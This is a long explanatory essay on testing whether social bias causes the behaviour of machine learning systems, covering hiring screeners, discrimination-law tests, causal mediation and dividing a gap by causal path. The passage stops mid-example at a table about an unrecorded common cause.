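# Testing how social bias causes the behaviour of machine learning systems

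## What a bias pathway is and what it takes to test one

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Employers, lenders, courts and hospitals use them to score people, and the scores often differ between women and men or between racial groups. An auditor can measure such a disparity, or gap, with only the system's outputs and a record of who belongs to which group, but needs more evidence to explain it. A bias pathway is a chain of causes that runs from a social pattern, such as the scarcity of women in engineering, through data, training and the model's internals to the system's behaviour. Testing a pathway means finding evidence that it produced the gap, when several other pathways could have produced the same one.

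Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that a team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers edited the programs to neutralise those terms, but had no guarantee that the models would not discriminate in some other way. One insider said that the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

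The account relies on five anonymous insiders and gives no pass rates. Besides the sex bias, the models often recommended unqualified people and produced nearly random results. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

### Where the gap could come from

Suppose a screener of this kind passes a smaller share of women than of men. Past decisions may be the cause. If a firm hired few women for ten years, accurate records of its choices will contain few successful women. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, follow a system from data collection to use and call this historical bias. It remains even when sampling and measurement are perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also classifies the Amazon case as historical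 bias.

The data may also include too few women for the model to learn much about them. Suresh and Guttag's example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, of which about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the photographs came from Pakistan or India. Sampling in proportion to the population does not always help, because a group that makes up 5% of the population still supplies few examples.

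More data will not help if the problem is the target, the quantity that developers train the model to predict. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other has a model that predicts human ratings of job candidates and scores women lower. He collects more women's records, but the model does not improve, because the problem is in the raters' judgements. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that a biased target can even leave a model more biased than its data. Its example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, with rearrest as a proxy for the risk of reoffending. A model that maximises accuracy on rearrest will treat traits that correlate with being Black as signs of high risk. According to the article, the same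 is probably true of most decision-making models, because the reasoning is not specific to COMPAS.

When a screener runs on a language model, bias may also enter through pretraining, fine-tuning, post-training or the prompt. In pretraining, developers train the model on a large general corpus, from which it learns associations between occupations and sexes, among other things. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular task, and post-training covers all the work that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers increasingly look to post-training for gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The prompt is the written instruction on how to judge an applicant.

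Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, show how hard it is to tell these stages apart from outside. They gave each of thirteen language models 48,048 pairs of applicant profiles, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, passed men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the twelve newer models passed women more often, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training explain the reversal. They may be right, but the models also differ in maker, size and pretraining data, and the experiment didn't vary these separately. They also conclude that the gap depends on the prompt, but they used only one prompt.

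Finally, people turn scores into decisions. They set the pass mark, and they trust the ranking to varying degrees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes automation bias, in which an operator treats the machine's rejection as final. Amazon's recruiters reportedly never relied on the rankings alone, so a gap in star ratings need not have led to an equal gap in interviews. Several of these causes can affect one system at the same time.

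### Observing and intervening

A researcher who compares the screener's decisions on résumés with and without the word "women's" is observing. If the researcher instead adds the word to a résumé, changes nothing else and runs the screener again, they are intervening, which means setting one variable to a chosen value and letting the rest of the system respond as it normally would. The intervention measures the effect of the word itself, whereas the observed difference may also reflect other differences between people who use the word and people who don't.

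The two answers can differ because of a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Suppose graduates of certain small colleges list women's clubs more often, and the screener gives graduates of those colleges lower scores. Attending one of these colleges then makes the word more likely and the score lower, so the word will be associated with low scores even if the screener ignores the word itself.

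A confounder can also hide an effect. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, construct an example in which a system decides which teachers to dismiss. It dismisses 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of teachers with strong ones, which looks fair. But in rich neighbourhoods it dismisses a quarter of the teachers with weak classes. Such classes are rare there, so these dismissals barely affect the averages. The dismissal rate would be 13% if an intervention gave every teacher a weak class, and about 4.4% if it gave every teacher a strong one.

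A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. In hiring, sex may influence which jobs people apply for, and the job influences the chance of passing. Makhlouf and colleagues give an invented set of 24 applications:

| Job | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible hours | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Fixed hours | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| All jobs | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

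The overall gap is zero, although women do better than men in the fixed-hours jobs. Most of the women applied for the flexible jobs, where passing is harder.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about group membership. Deleting the sex field from a résumé leaves many proxies in place, a problem Amazon's engineers had reason to worry about. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of a hobby that is more common among men, and contrast it with education, which an employer may legitimately consider. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, make the same distinction between a home address and a record of community service, in an example about applicants' political beliefs. In a causal diagram, the hobby and education are both mediators between sex and the decision. They are separated only by a judgement about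 what employers may take into account, which no dataset contains.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses an example of two universities to show why the paths need separate measurement. At the first, admission depends only on the department, and 10% of applicants get into the arts and 80% into the sciences. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to the sciences, so 45% of women and 59% of men get in. The second university ignores the department and admits 10% of women and 24% of men. Both have a gap of 14 points, but only the second uses sex in its decisions. A researcher could tell the two apart with records of who applied to which department, but not from the gap alone.

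The usual definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013). Let x be the group signal (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) and let m be the value of the mediator, here the type of job. Y(x, m) is the outcome when the signal is x and the mediator is m. M(x) is the mediator's value when the signal is x, and E is the average over applicants.

The total effect is the change in the outcome when the signal changes and the mediator responds as it normally would:

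Total effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The direct effect changes the signal but keeps the mediator at the value it would have had without the change:

Direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The indirect effect keeps the signal as it was and gives the mediator the value it would have had after the change:

Indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

We can calculate the effects from the table above if its pass rates are the screener's true response to each combination and there is no confounder. The total effect is 5/12 − 5/12, or zero. To find the direct effect, we apply the women's pass rates to the men's mix of jobs, which gives (1/3 × 1/4) + (2/3 × 3/4) = 7/12, about 17 points above the men's actual rate. To find the indirect effect, we apply the men's pass rates to the women's mix of jobs, which gives (2/3 × 1/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 4/12, about 8 points below the men's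 actual rate. So this screener favours women directly but disadvantages them through the kind of job they apply for.

The direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total effect because job type matters more for the women in the table than for the men. Pearl shows that the two are guaranteed to sum to the total only in linear models, which have no such interactions.

In a discrimination case, Pearl interprets the direct effect as the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the change if men had women's qualifications. American courts have asked about something close to the direct effect: whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race or sex and everything else had been the same. The term Y(1, M(0)) is hard to estimate because it combines a woman's signal with the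 mediator value of a man, and nobody can observe one person under both conditions. Estimates from ordinary records therefore depend on assumptions about confounders.

### The parts of a language model

A computer model, unlike a person, can process the same case twice. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this to apply Pearl's definitions within language models, treating the models' parts as the mediators.

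A language model takes a stretch of text and gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the words "The nurse said that", a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. A screener can work the same way. Gao and colleagues, for example, ended their prompt by asking for one word, yes or no.

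The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through a chain of layers, as *VISIT* (2023) describes, and converts the final list into probabilities for the next word. Each layer adds its results to a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers can use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this stream as the channel through which the parts of the model exchange information.

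An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text. For example, a head might carry information from "nurse" to a later "she". The head assigns weights that sum to one to the words it draws on. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each. An activation is a number that part of the model produces while processing a text. Activations change with the input, while the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same from one text to the next.

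*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, such as attention heads, where computation happens, from features, which are variables that the activations represent. The model's design specifies which heads exist, but the claim that some pattern of activations represents "this applicant is a woman" is a hypothesis that researchers have to test.

### What counts as evidence of a path

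These distinctions have practical weight. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues recount, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The question that divides researchers is which evidence entitles someone to say that a particular path produced a gap. There are six main views:

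- Auditors rely on measured gaps, and hold that a large and stable difference between groups calls for a response whatever produced it.
- Plečko and Bareinboim divide an observed gap among its paths with the help of an explicit causal diagram, an approach that Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, extends to models that generate text and images.
- Researchers who run paired tests, as Gao and colleagues do, want to see the decision change when they alter the group signal and nothing else.
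- For *Position* (2026), measuring bias after training is not enough, because it cannot tell anyone which change in the training data would produce a given result.
- Vig and colleagues look for the cause inside the model, by altering its components and recording how the output changes.
- *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) objects that belonging to a sex or a race is not a matter of having one detachable trait, so that there may be no separate "effect of sex" for the other methods to find.

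## What audits of data and outputs show and what they leave open

Auditors have good reasons to hold that a large gap calls for a response whatever caused it. A qualified woman whom a screener rejects loses the interview whether the cause was old hiring records, a badly chosen target or the wording of a prompt. Companies also often withhold the formula behind a score and the data used to train it. Outsiders can then only compare the score with people's outcomes and group membership, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Some gaps also appear only when a system is in use, among the people who actually apply.

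### Outcomes in discrimination law

American employment law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, which depends on outcomes. In disparate treatment, an employer treats someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. In disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group, and the employer cannot justify it by the needs of the job. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had a significant connection with doing the jobs well, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that lack of intent did not make the requirements lawful.

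To decide which gaps deserve attention, federal agencies use the four-fifths rule, which comes from their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), publishes the text. Agencies calculate an impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Agencies generally treat a ratio of pass rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If a screener passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. Agencies may still act on a smaller difference if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of the group from applying. They may disregard a larger difference if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual mix of applicants. This last exception matters for causal questions because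 the ratio depends on who applies as well as on how the employer chooses.

A low ratio alone does not decide a lawsuit. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Justice Department, Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) describes three steps in a case that goes to trial. The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

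Even a claim about outcomes therefore includes a limited causal question. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that workers suing an Alaskan salmon cannery could not rely only on the high share of nonwhite workers in cannery jobs and their low share in other jobs. The workers had to identify the hiring practice that produced the imbalance, but not explain how it did so. Someone suing over a screening algorithm may likewise be able to show that its recommendations caused a gap without knowing which features or training records were responsible.

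The Office of Legal Counsel argued for a stricter test in an opinion dated 9 June 2026. It called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because, in its view, they press employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. It would allow disparate-impact claims only where the circumstances suggest intentional discrimination, and plaintiffs would have to show from the start that the practice itself, rather than outside factors or the employer's other actions, caused the gap. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has treated both kinds of claim as enforceable for many years, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

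The EEOC plans to withdraw its part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would not repeal the statute, where Congress set out the three steps in 1991.

### Four million applications through one vendor

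*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied the recommendations that one vendor, pymetrics, made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About 3.4 million applicants sent 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions. Pymetrics supplied the data for independent research and could not edit or veto the results.

Applicants for these positions play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants for a position. Each position attracted 2,404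 applications on average, so employers were unlikely to consider applicants who were not recommended.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. None of these differences comes close to violating the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics's own researchers had pooled the data the same way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

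But the Guidelines assess the selection process for a job, and no single employer offers all 1,746 positions. Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated separate ratios for every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

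| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

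The figures of 25.87% and 14.74% are the shares of applications that went to affected positions. Many of those applications succeeded, so the figures do not show how many failed because of race. Both figures may be too low, because about 60% of applicants had not stated their race and many positions had too few applicants who had.

To explain why pooling data hid the problem, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a vendor that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. In an invented case, half of each group applies for each kind of job. The vendor recommends 80% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants for the warehouse, but 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for finance. Both groups have an overall rate of 55%, although the rate for Black applicants in finance is 0.6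 times the rate for white applicants. This matters in New York City, which requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, because the city's official guidance appears to tell auditors to merge a vendor's data from many employers.

Nobody could have inferred these results from the system's design. The games contain no overt information about race, and pymetrics tries to remove such gaps from each model before clients use it. The applicants for a given position may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model.

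With an audit on this scale, researchers can also follow one person across employers. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations. Some of these cases would occur by chance. If two employers each independently reject half of their applicants, a quarter of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both. The pymetrics data contained more such people than chance would produce, however many positions they had applied to. The researchers compared this with an experiment in which the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every employer rejected matched chance. Bommasani and colleagues think the difference may arise because many employers rely on a single vendor.

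The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team designed its fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and someone who suits few jobs will be rejected often, even by employers with nothing in common. Applicant quality is therefore a possible confounder, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of it.

The researchers could find adverse impact without such a measure, but they would need one to explain it. Pymetrics trained each model on employees chosen by the employer, so an old hiring preference could have passed into the scores. The games might reward experience that is more common in one group, or applicants for a position might have differed by group in ways that mattered for the job. The researchers could not tell how well the models picked good employees. Nor could they tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally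 useful model with a smaller gap, which a plaintiff would need to show in the third step of a lawsuit. Stanford HAI's article goes beyond the data in concluding that the tools "increase racial bias", because showing an increase would require a comparison with the people the same employers would have chosen without the tools.

### Two worlds with the same gap

When Bommasani and colleagues split the data by position, they found gaps that the totals had concealed. Splitting data can also make a gap disappear. A variant of Plečko and Bareinboim's two universities, which had the same gap for different reasons, shows what this means for an auditor. Take a university that admits 50% of men and 30% of women. In world one, every department admits 50% of the men and 30% of the women who apply to it. In world two, there is an easier department that admits 60% of its applicants and a harder one that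 admits 20%, and neither pays any attention to sex. But 75% of men apply to the easier department and only 25% of women do. The totals are:

Men: (0.75 × 60%) + (0.25 × 20%) = 50%

Women: (0.25 × 60%) + (0.75 × 20%) = 30%

An auditor who has only each applicant's sex and the decision cannot tell the two worlds apart by collecting a larger sample, because both produce the same table however many people apply. The auditor needs identification, which means showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. In world one, the university should examine how its departments judge women. In world two, that would achieve nothing, and the university should instead ask why women apply where they do and why the harder department has so few places.

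A record of each applicant's department again resolves the question, and methods for dividing a gap among its causal paths start from such records. An auditor with an unexplained gap may need more than additional variables, although these could help. In world one, for instance, the 20-point gap might shrink if the auditor added exam results.

### Why more features need not help

Hardt and colleagues proved that adding columns to the data may still not show whether social bias caused a system's behaviour. They call a test oblivious if it uses only the true outcome, group membership and the score or prediction. The four-fifths rule is oblivious because it needs only decisions and groups. Equal opportunity, a test they proposed, is also oblivious. In lending, it compares the groups' approval rates among people who would repay. The joint distribution of the three variables, meaning how often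 each combination of values occurs, determines the result of every oblivious test.

Their proof uses two scenarios, which we can illustrate with a lender. Let A be the applicant's group, either +1 or −1, with half of the applicants in each. Let Y be +1 for someone who repays and −1 for someone who defaults. The lender wants the score R that best predicts Y.

In the profiling scenario, 88% of group +1 and 12% of group −1 repay, for reasons the lender does not observe. Each applicant has a financial record, X₂, which equals Y (whether they are a good payer) plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because the record is imperfect, the lender can predict repayment better by also using the group, A, or a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. The best score is R = A + X₂.

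In the wealth scenario, the group affects an applicant's wealth, X₃, and only wealth affects repayment. The probability of repaying is 1/(1 + e^(−2X₃)), so it rises with wealth and is one half when wealth is zero. In each group, wealth follows a bell curve centred on 0 for 12% of people. For the other 88%, the curve is centred on 2 in group +1 and on −2 in group −1. The best score is wealth alone, R = X₃.

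To show that A, Y and R have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, we need to check three things:

1. The groups are the same size in both, by construction.
2. Within each group, the scores have the same distribution. In the profiling scenario, members of group +1 who repay have records centred on 1, and therefore scores centred on 2. Those who default have records centred on −1, and scores centred on 0. These cases make up 88% and 12% of the group, which matches the distribution of wealth in the wealth scenario. The same calculation works for group −1.
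3. At each score, people are equally likely to repay. In the profiling scenario, the odds of repaying are e^(2A) before the lender sees the record, and the record multiplies them by e^(2X₂). The result is e^(2(A + X₂)), or e^(2R). In the wealth scenario, the formula for repayment also gives odds of e^(2R).

Because these three pieces determine the joint distribution, every oblivious test gives the same result in both scenarios. If the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, it approves about 92% of group +1 and 8% of group −1. Among people who would repay, it approves 98% of group +1 and 50% of group −1.

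Yet the scenarios have different effects on individuals. Two applicants with a score of 1, one from each group, both have an 88% chance of repaying. In the wealth scenario, they are equally wealthy. In the profiling scenario, the applicant from group +1 has a financial record of 0, while the applicant from group −1 needed a record of 2 to get the same score.

An auditor who has the stand-in for the group, the financial record and the applicant's wealth may still be unable to tell which causal diagram produced the data. Hardt and colleagues show that, in such a dataset, wealth can equal the stand-in plus the record for every person. The auditor can then describe the score as wealth or as the stand-in plus the record, and either diagram fits the data. Even the lender's formula would not show which diagram is correct, because the two ways of writing it always give the same number.

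In the university example, recording the department worked because the auditor also knew how admissions happen. Applicants choose a department before anyone decides on their application, and the choice does not change their sex. The auditor could not learn this order of events from the table. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, also gives two causal diagrams that share a joint distribution but call for different judgements about fairness. Kilbertus proposes that researchers spend less effort looking for the right statistical criterion and more on stating their assumptions about how the data were generated.

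Hardt and colleagues chose their numbers so that the distributions would match, but real data can rule out some explanations. The wealth scenario, for example, implies that equally wealthy people repay at the same rate in both groups, so an auditor who found a large difference could reject that scenario. The proof shows that no oblivious test can reliably separate profiling from an innocent use of wealth, and that an auditor may be unable to do so even with a complete set of features.

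### When the data and the outputs are skewed in the same way

Auditors also examine training data, usually by counting how often each group appears. If a system does badly on a group that is rare in the data, the rarity seems to explain the poor performance. Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made this explanation familiar. As Kilbertus recounts, it tested commercial software that classified people as male or female from photographs. Accuracy differed substantially by sex and skin tone, and the software misclassified darker-skinned women most often.

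Those products are long out of date, but such results are still hard to explain. Plausible causes include too few photographs of darker-skinned women in the training data, cameras that capture less detail in darker faces, and errors in the labels. A test of finished products cannot separate these explanations. Even if a company opened its dataset and auditors found few darker-skinned women in it, they would know only that the shortage and the higher error rate occur together. To show that one caused the other, someone would have to train the same model on a different mix of photographs and measure the errors again. The outcome is uncertain, because Ryan Steed and colleagues found that rebalancing a dataset could fail to remove a gap from a pretrained model.

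Comparing the size of the skews is also hard. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's outputs are more skewed than its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked for it in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. Its developers had trained it on images and captions from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web. For each of 62 occupations, the researchers wrote four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images from each prompt. They used software to classify the people in the generated images and in the training images as male or female.

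Let G be the percentage of women in the generated images for an occupation and T the percentage in the training images. Then:

Amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

In the study's example, women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers but 10% of the generated ones. The gap from an even split therefore grows from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which suggests that the model exaggerates stereotypes well beyond their level in the training data.

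But the captions differed from the prompts, which never mentioned sex. More than half of the captions stated the person's sex, and caption writers mention it more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated it for 68% of the images of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. A prompt for an engineer therefore resembles the captions that say only "engineer". In the researchers' example, only 10% of the images with those captions show women, the same share as in the generated images. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training images whose captions were closer to the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts.

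| What the researchers compared | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Prompts with all captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Prompts with captions that do not state the person's sex | 8.66 |
| Prompts with the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Prompts with the most similar captions that do not state sex | 4.35 |
| Captions used as prompts, with the same captions | 0.68 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared when the captions resembled the prompts. The remaining 4.35 points are an average, and the remainder was clearly above zero for two of the four prompts. A caption such as "female mechanic" largely determines the sex of the person the model draws, which makes the figure of 0.68 less impressive. For captions that did not state the person's sex, amplification was 2.05 points.

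Seshadri and colleagues compare their result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The university's gap in world two behaves the same way. In each case, an auditor has to decide which subgroups make a fair comparison, and that decision depends on how the auditor thinks the data came about.

Even a perfect match between training images and outputs would not establish what caused the skew in the outputs. Stable Diffusion interprets prompts with part of another model, CLIP, whose developers did not publish its training data. If few engineers are women, photographs of engineers on the web will mostly show men, and both LAION and CLIP's training data are likely to reflect that. The scarcity of women in engineering would then be a confounder, because it could make the outputs resemble LAION even if much of the skew came through CLIP.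 Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how much CLIP contributed.

### Acting before the cause is known

Auditors can accept all of this and still argue that a gap may call for action before anyone has explained it. Hardt and colleagues take a similar position, treating tests as a way to find concerns that need a closer look, not as proof of fairness or unfairness. They also showed how to correct a score using only the joint distribution of outcomes, groups and scores.

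"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" tests a correction for unequal lending decisions on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With one cut-off for everybody, a lender would approve Black people who pay their debts much less often than white or Asian people who do. The correction sets a separate cut-off for each group so that reliable payers have the same chance of approval in all of them. The lender would then keep 92.8% of the highest possible profit, compared with 99.3% under the single cut-off. A lender can apply the correction without knowing why the scores differ between groups.

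The same correction can be right for one cause and questionable for another. In both scenarios, Hardt and colleagues correct the score by subtracting the group, R − A. In the profiling scenario, this leaves only the applicant's financial record, which seems an obvious improvement. In the wealth scenario, it gives equally wealthy applicants different scores according to their group, which the researchers call "corrective discrimination". Some people would defend that as a remedy for unequal wealth, but an employer that did something similar would be making the kind of race-based decision that the Office of Legal Counsel objects to.

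*Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025) describes a simulation based on data from an age discrimination experiment, in which employers had called back older applicants less often than otherwise comparable younger ones. The researchers altered the data so that one group was better qualified. Popular methods for equalising outcomes then began to discriminate, because they treated the difference in qualifications as a bias to remove.

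Other responses carry less of this risk. A regulator can demand an explanation, and an employer can stop rejecting people automatically while it looks for one. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access to hiring algorithms. Under the Guidelines, an employer with two equally valid selection procedures should use the one with less adverse impact. To choose between two screeners, the employer can run both on the same applicants, compare the gaps and the quality of the people selected, and switch to the better one before researchers work out why the other produced a larger gap.

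## Splitting an observed gap by causal path

To remove the cause of a gap, a researcher needs to know how much of the gap came through each path. Plečko and Bareinboim hold that researchers can estimate this from ordinary records if they first state which variables may affect which others. Hardt and colleagues proved that the records are not enough without such a statement.

### Writing down how the data arose

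A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each recorded variable. Each equation calculates its variable from other recorded variables and a background term, which stands for everything the researcher did not record. For example, suppose an invented university has an easier and a harder department. The variable x is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and d is 1 for an applicant to the easier department and 0 for an applicant to the harder one.

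Chance of choosing the easier department = 0.75 − 0.50x

Chance of admission = 0.20 − 0.10x + 0.40d

75% of men and 25% of women apply to the easier department, which admits 60% of its male applicants and 50% of its female applicants. The harder department admits 20% of its male applicants and 10% of its female applicants. The background terms determine which department each person applies to and whether they are admitted. To calculate the result of an intervention, the researcher replaces one equation with a fixed value and recalculates the rest.

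Researchers rarely know the equations, so they usually draw a causal diagram, which records only the inputs of each variable. An arrow from sex to admission means that sex may directly affect admission. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption, because it rules out a direct effect. A two-headed arrow joins two variables that may share an unrecorded cause.

A full diagram of dozens of variables is hard to draw. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore sort the variables into four boxes, an arrangement they call the Standard Fairness Model:

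- the group, such as sex or race;
- confounders, such as age, which may go along with group membership but are not effects of it;
- mediators, such as education, which the group may affect;
- the outcome.

The group and the confounders may affect the mediators, and all three may affect the outcome. The only two-headed arrow joins the group and the confounders. For COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and sex as confounders between race and the score, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. They prove that arrows between variables in the same box do not change the effects described below, so a researcher only has to put each variable in the right box.

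### Dividing the gap

The method moves from the women's admission rate to the men's in three steps. It starts with the rate at which the university actually admits women. The first step is to ask what that rate would be if the university treated the same women as men but they kept their own mediators. The second step also gives them the mediators they would have had as men. The third replaces these women with the actual men, who may differ in age or other background. The changes along the way are the direct, indirect and spurious parts of the gap. In the notation used earlier for Pearl's effects, where M is the mediator:

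Direct = E[Y(0, M(1)) | women] − E[Y(1, M(1)) | women]

Indirect = E[Y(0, M(0)) | women] − E[Y(0, M(1)) | women]

Spurious = E[Y(0, M(0)) | men] − E[Y(0, M(0)) | women]

Unlike Pearl's effects, these parts always add up to the whole gap, because each step starts where the previous one ended.

To estimate the admission rate of women whom the university treats as men, the researcher uses men who have the same background and mediators:

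E[Y(0, M(1)) | women] = Σ P(admitted | man, z, m) × P(m | woman, z) × P(z | woman)

For each combination of background z and mediator m, the formula multiplies the men's admission rate by the share of women with that combination, then adds up the results. This works only if every combination that occurs among women also occurs among men and if, as the diagram assumes, no unrecorded variable affects both the mediator and the outcome.

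The university example has no background variables, so the calculation is short. If women kept their choice of department but were admitted at men's rates in each one, their overall admission rate would be (25% × 60%) + (75% × 20%) = 30%. The actual rates are 20% for women and 50% for men, so 10 points of the 30-point gap are direct and 20 come through the choice of department.

An average direct effect can hide discrimination. In an example by Plečko and Bareinboim, a startup is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a comparable young man, and 20 percentage points less likely to hire an older man than a comparable older woman. If half of the applicants are young, the average direct effect is zero. The researcher has to calculate the effect separately for each age group to find the discrimination.

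Such examples are based on graduate admissions at Berkeley. Peter Bickel and colleagues reported in 1975 that the university had admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, a gap of 9 points. Plečko and Bareinboim give a gap of 14 points, which matches a widely used table of the six largest departments but not the whole university. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) note in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that women had applied to more competitive departments and, after adjustment for department, were admitted at a slightly higher rate than men.

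On this reading, the direct effect slightly favoured women, and the gap came from applicants' choice of department. Plečko and Bareinboim say that society may be to blame for the incentives behind that choice even if the university did not discriminate.

### An unrecorded common cause

The adjustment at Berkeley, like the split at the invented university, assumes that men and women who apply to the same department are otherwise comparable. Suppose instead that the invented university has three kinds of applicant: some are set on the easier department, some are set on the harder one, and the rest are undecided. No one records which kind each applicant is. The undecided apply to the department that is customary for their sex, and they are better prepared for the easier department than for the harder one. Neither department considers sex when admitting applicants.

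| Kind of applicant | Share of each sex | Men apply to | Women apply to | Chance at easier department | Chance at harder department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set on the easier subject | 25% | Easier | Easier | 50% | Never apply |
| Set on the harder subject | 25% | Harder | Harder | Never apply | 20% |
| Undecided | 50% | Easier | Harder | 65% | 5% |

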